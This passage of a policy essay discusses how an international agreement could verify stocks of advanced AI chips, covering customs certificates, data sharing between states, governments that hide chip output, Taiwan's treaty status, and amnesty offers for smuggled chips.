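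A much older model dates from the Cold War, when Western countries that restricted trade with the Soviet bloc used import certificates and delivery verifications. The importing government first certified that the buyer had promised not to divert the goods, and its customs office later confirmed that they had arrived. Singapore still issues both documents when a foreign supplier needs them. They could give a Taiwanese exporter official confirmation that goods had reached Singapore, but not that they were still there a month later.

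Singapore reported receiving limited help from the United States in its Megaspeed investigation, which suggests that even friendly governments are far from exchanging such records routinely. Criminal investigators often guard evidence more closely than customs offices guard trade data, so an agreement on regular reports might avoid some of these difficulties. But the United States and China, whose relations are worse, would find it much harder to share records about every company than Singapore and the United States did about one.

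### Would the system survive a state that cheats?

The case for sharing data is strongest at the start of the supply chain. A few companies design almost all advanced accelerators, and they already record their sales and the chips' serial numbers. If the manufacturer reports a sale, a buyer who later lies about the chip cannot erase that record, and there will be a gap between the number of chips sold and the number that can be shown to an inspector.

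A government that controls both the chip factory and the customs office could avoid creating that gap by telling a domestic chipmaker to leave part of its output out of the registry. No foreign record would contradict the registry. Scher and Thiergart would therefore place inspectors and cameras in chip factories and monitor sales of the machines that make chips. Trade data can support such inspections for chips made in China but cannot replace them.

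A determined government can keep its declarations incomplete for years, as Syria did after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. It amended its first declaration 20 times. Between 2014 and the end of 2024, the OPCW raised 26 issues about Syria's declarations and resolved only seven, because it could keep asking questions but could not make the government answer them. This counts against any agreement that relies on declarations alone. However, comparing the declarations with other evidence did reveal four research sites, a production plant and work on six chemical agents that Syria had originally left out.

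Chinese officials could also reasonably fear that records collected for an arms-control agreement would help the United States find and punish companies that evade its export controls. There is a precedent for such mistrust, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to spy on the Iraqi military. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods for later international agreements. The technical experience would be useful, but China may be less willing to accept methods as neutral if they were first used against it.

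Agreements usually address this risk by limiting how governments can use the data, as the Trade Facilitation Agreement does. A neutral office could also hold the records and release only unexplained mismatches. That would reduce but not remove the risk, because American investigators would most like to see the mismatches that involve Chinese buyers.

Taiwan's status is a further obstacle. China opposes Taiwan's participation in treaties as a state, but an agreement without the main exporter of accelerators would have little value. The IAEA handles the same problem by inspecting nuclear sites in Taiwan, which is not a member, under an agreement that also involves the United States. A chip agreement could copy that arrangement, or Taiwanese companies could report directly to the registry.

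Smuggled chips are harder to deal with. Their holders would have to admit to possessing illegally exported goods, and might lose the chips or their foreign suppliers. If the holders stay silent, the chips will appear as losses in the countries they disappeared from. With complete sales records, inspectors could add up these losses to estimate how many chips are missing worldwide. That estimate would be much better than current smuggling estimates, but inspectors still wouldn't know which buildings to search.

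Scher and colleagues propose paying people to declare their chips. Governments could buy the chips or let holders keep them in monitored data centres, perhaps with cheap electricity as an incentive. They would also buy broken chips, so that nobody could repair them for use in a hidden cluster. The offer would probably need a US promise not to prosecute holders or cut off their suppliers. Many American officials would see that promise as a reward for smuggling, but without it holders would have little reason to come forward.
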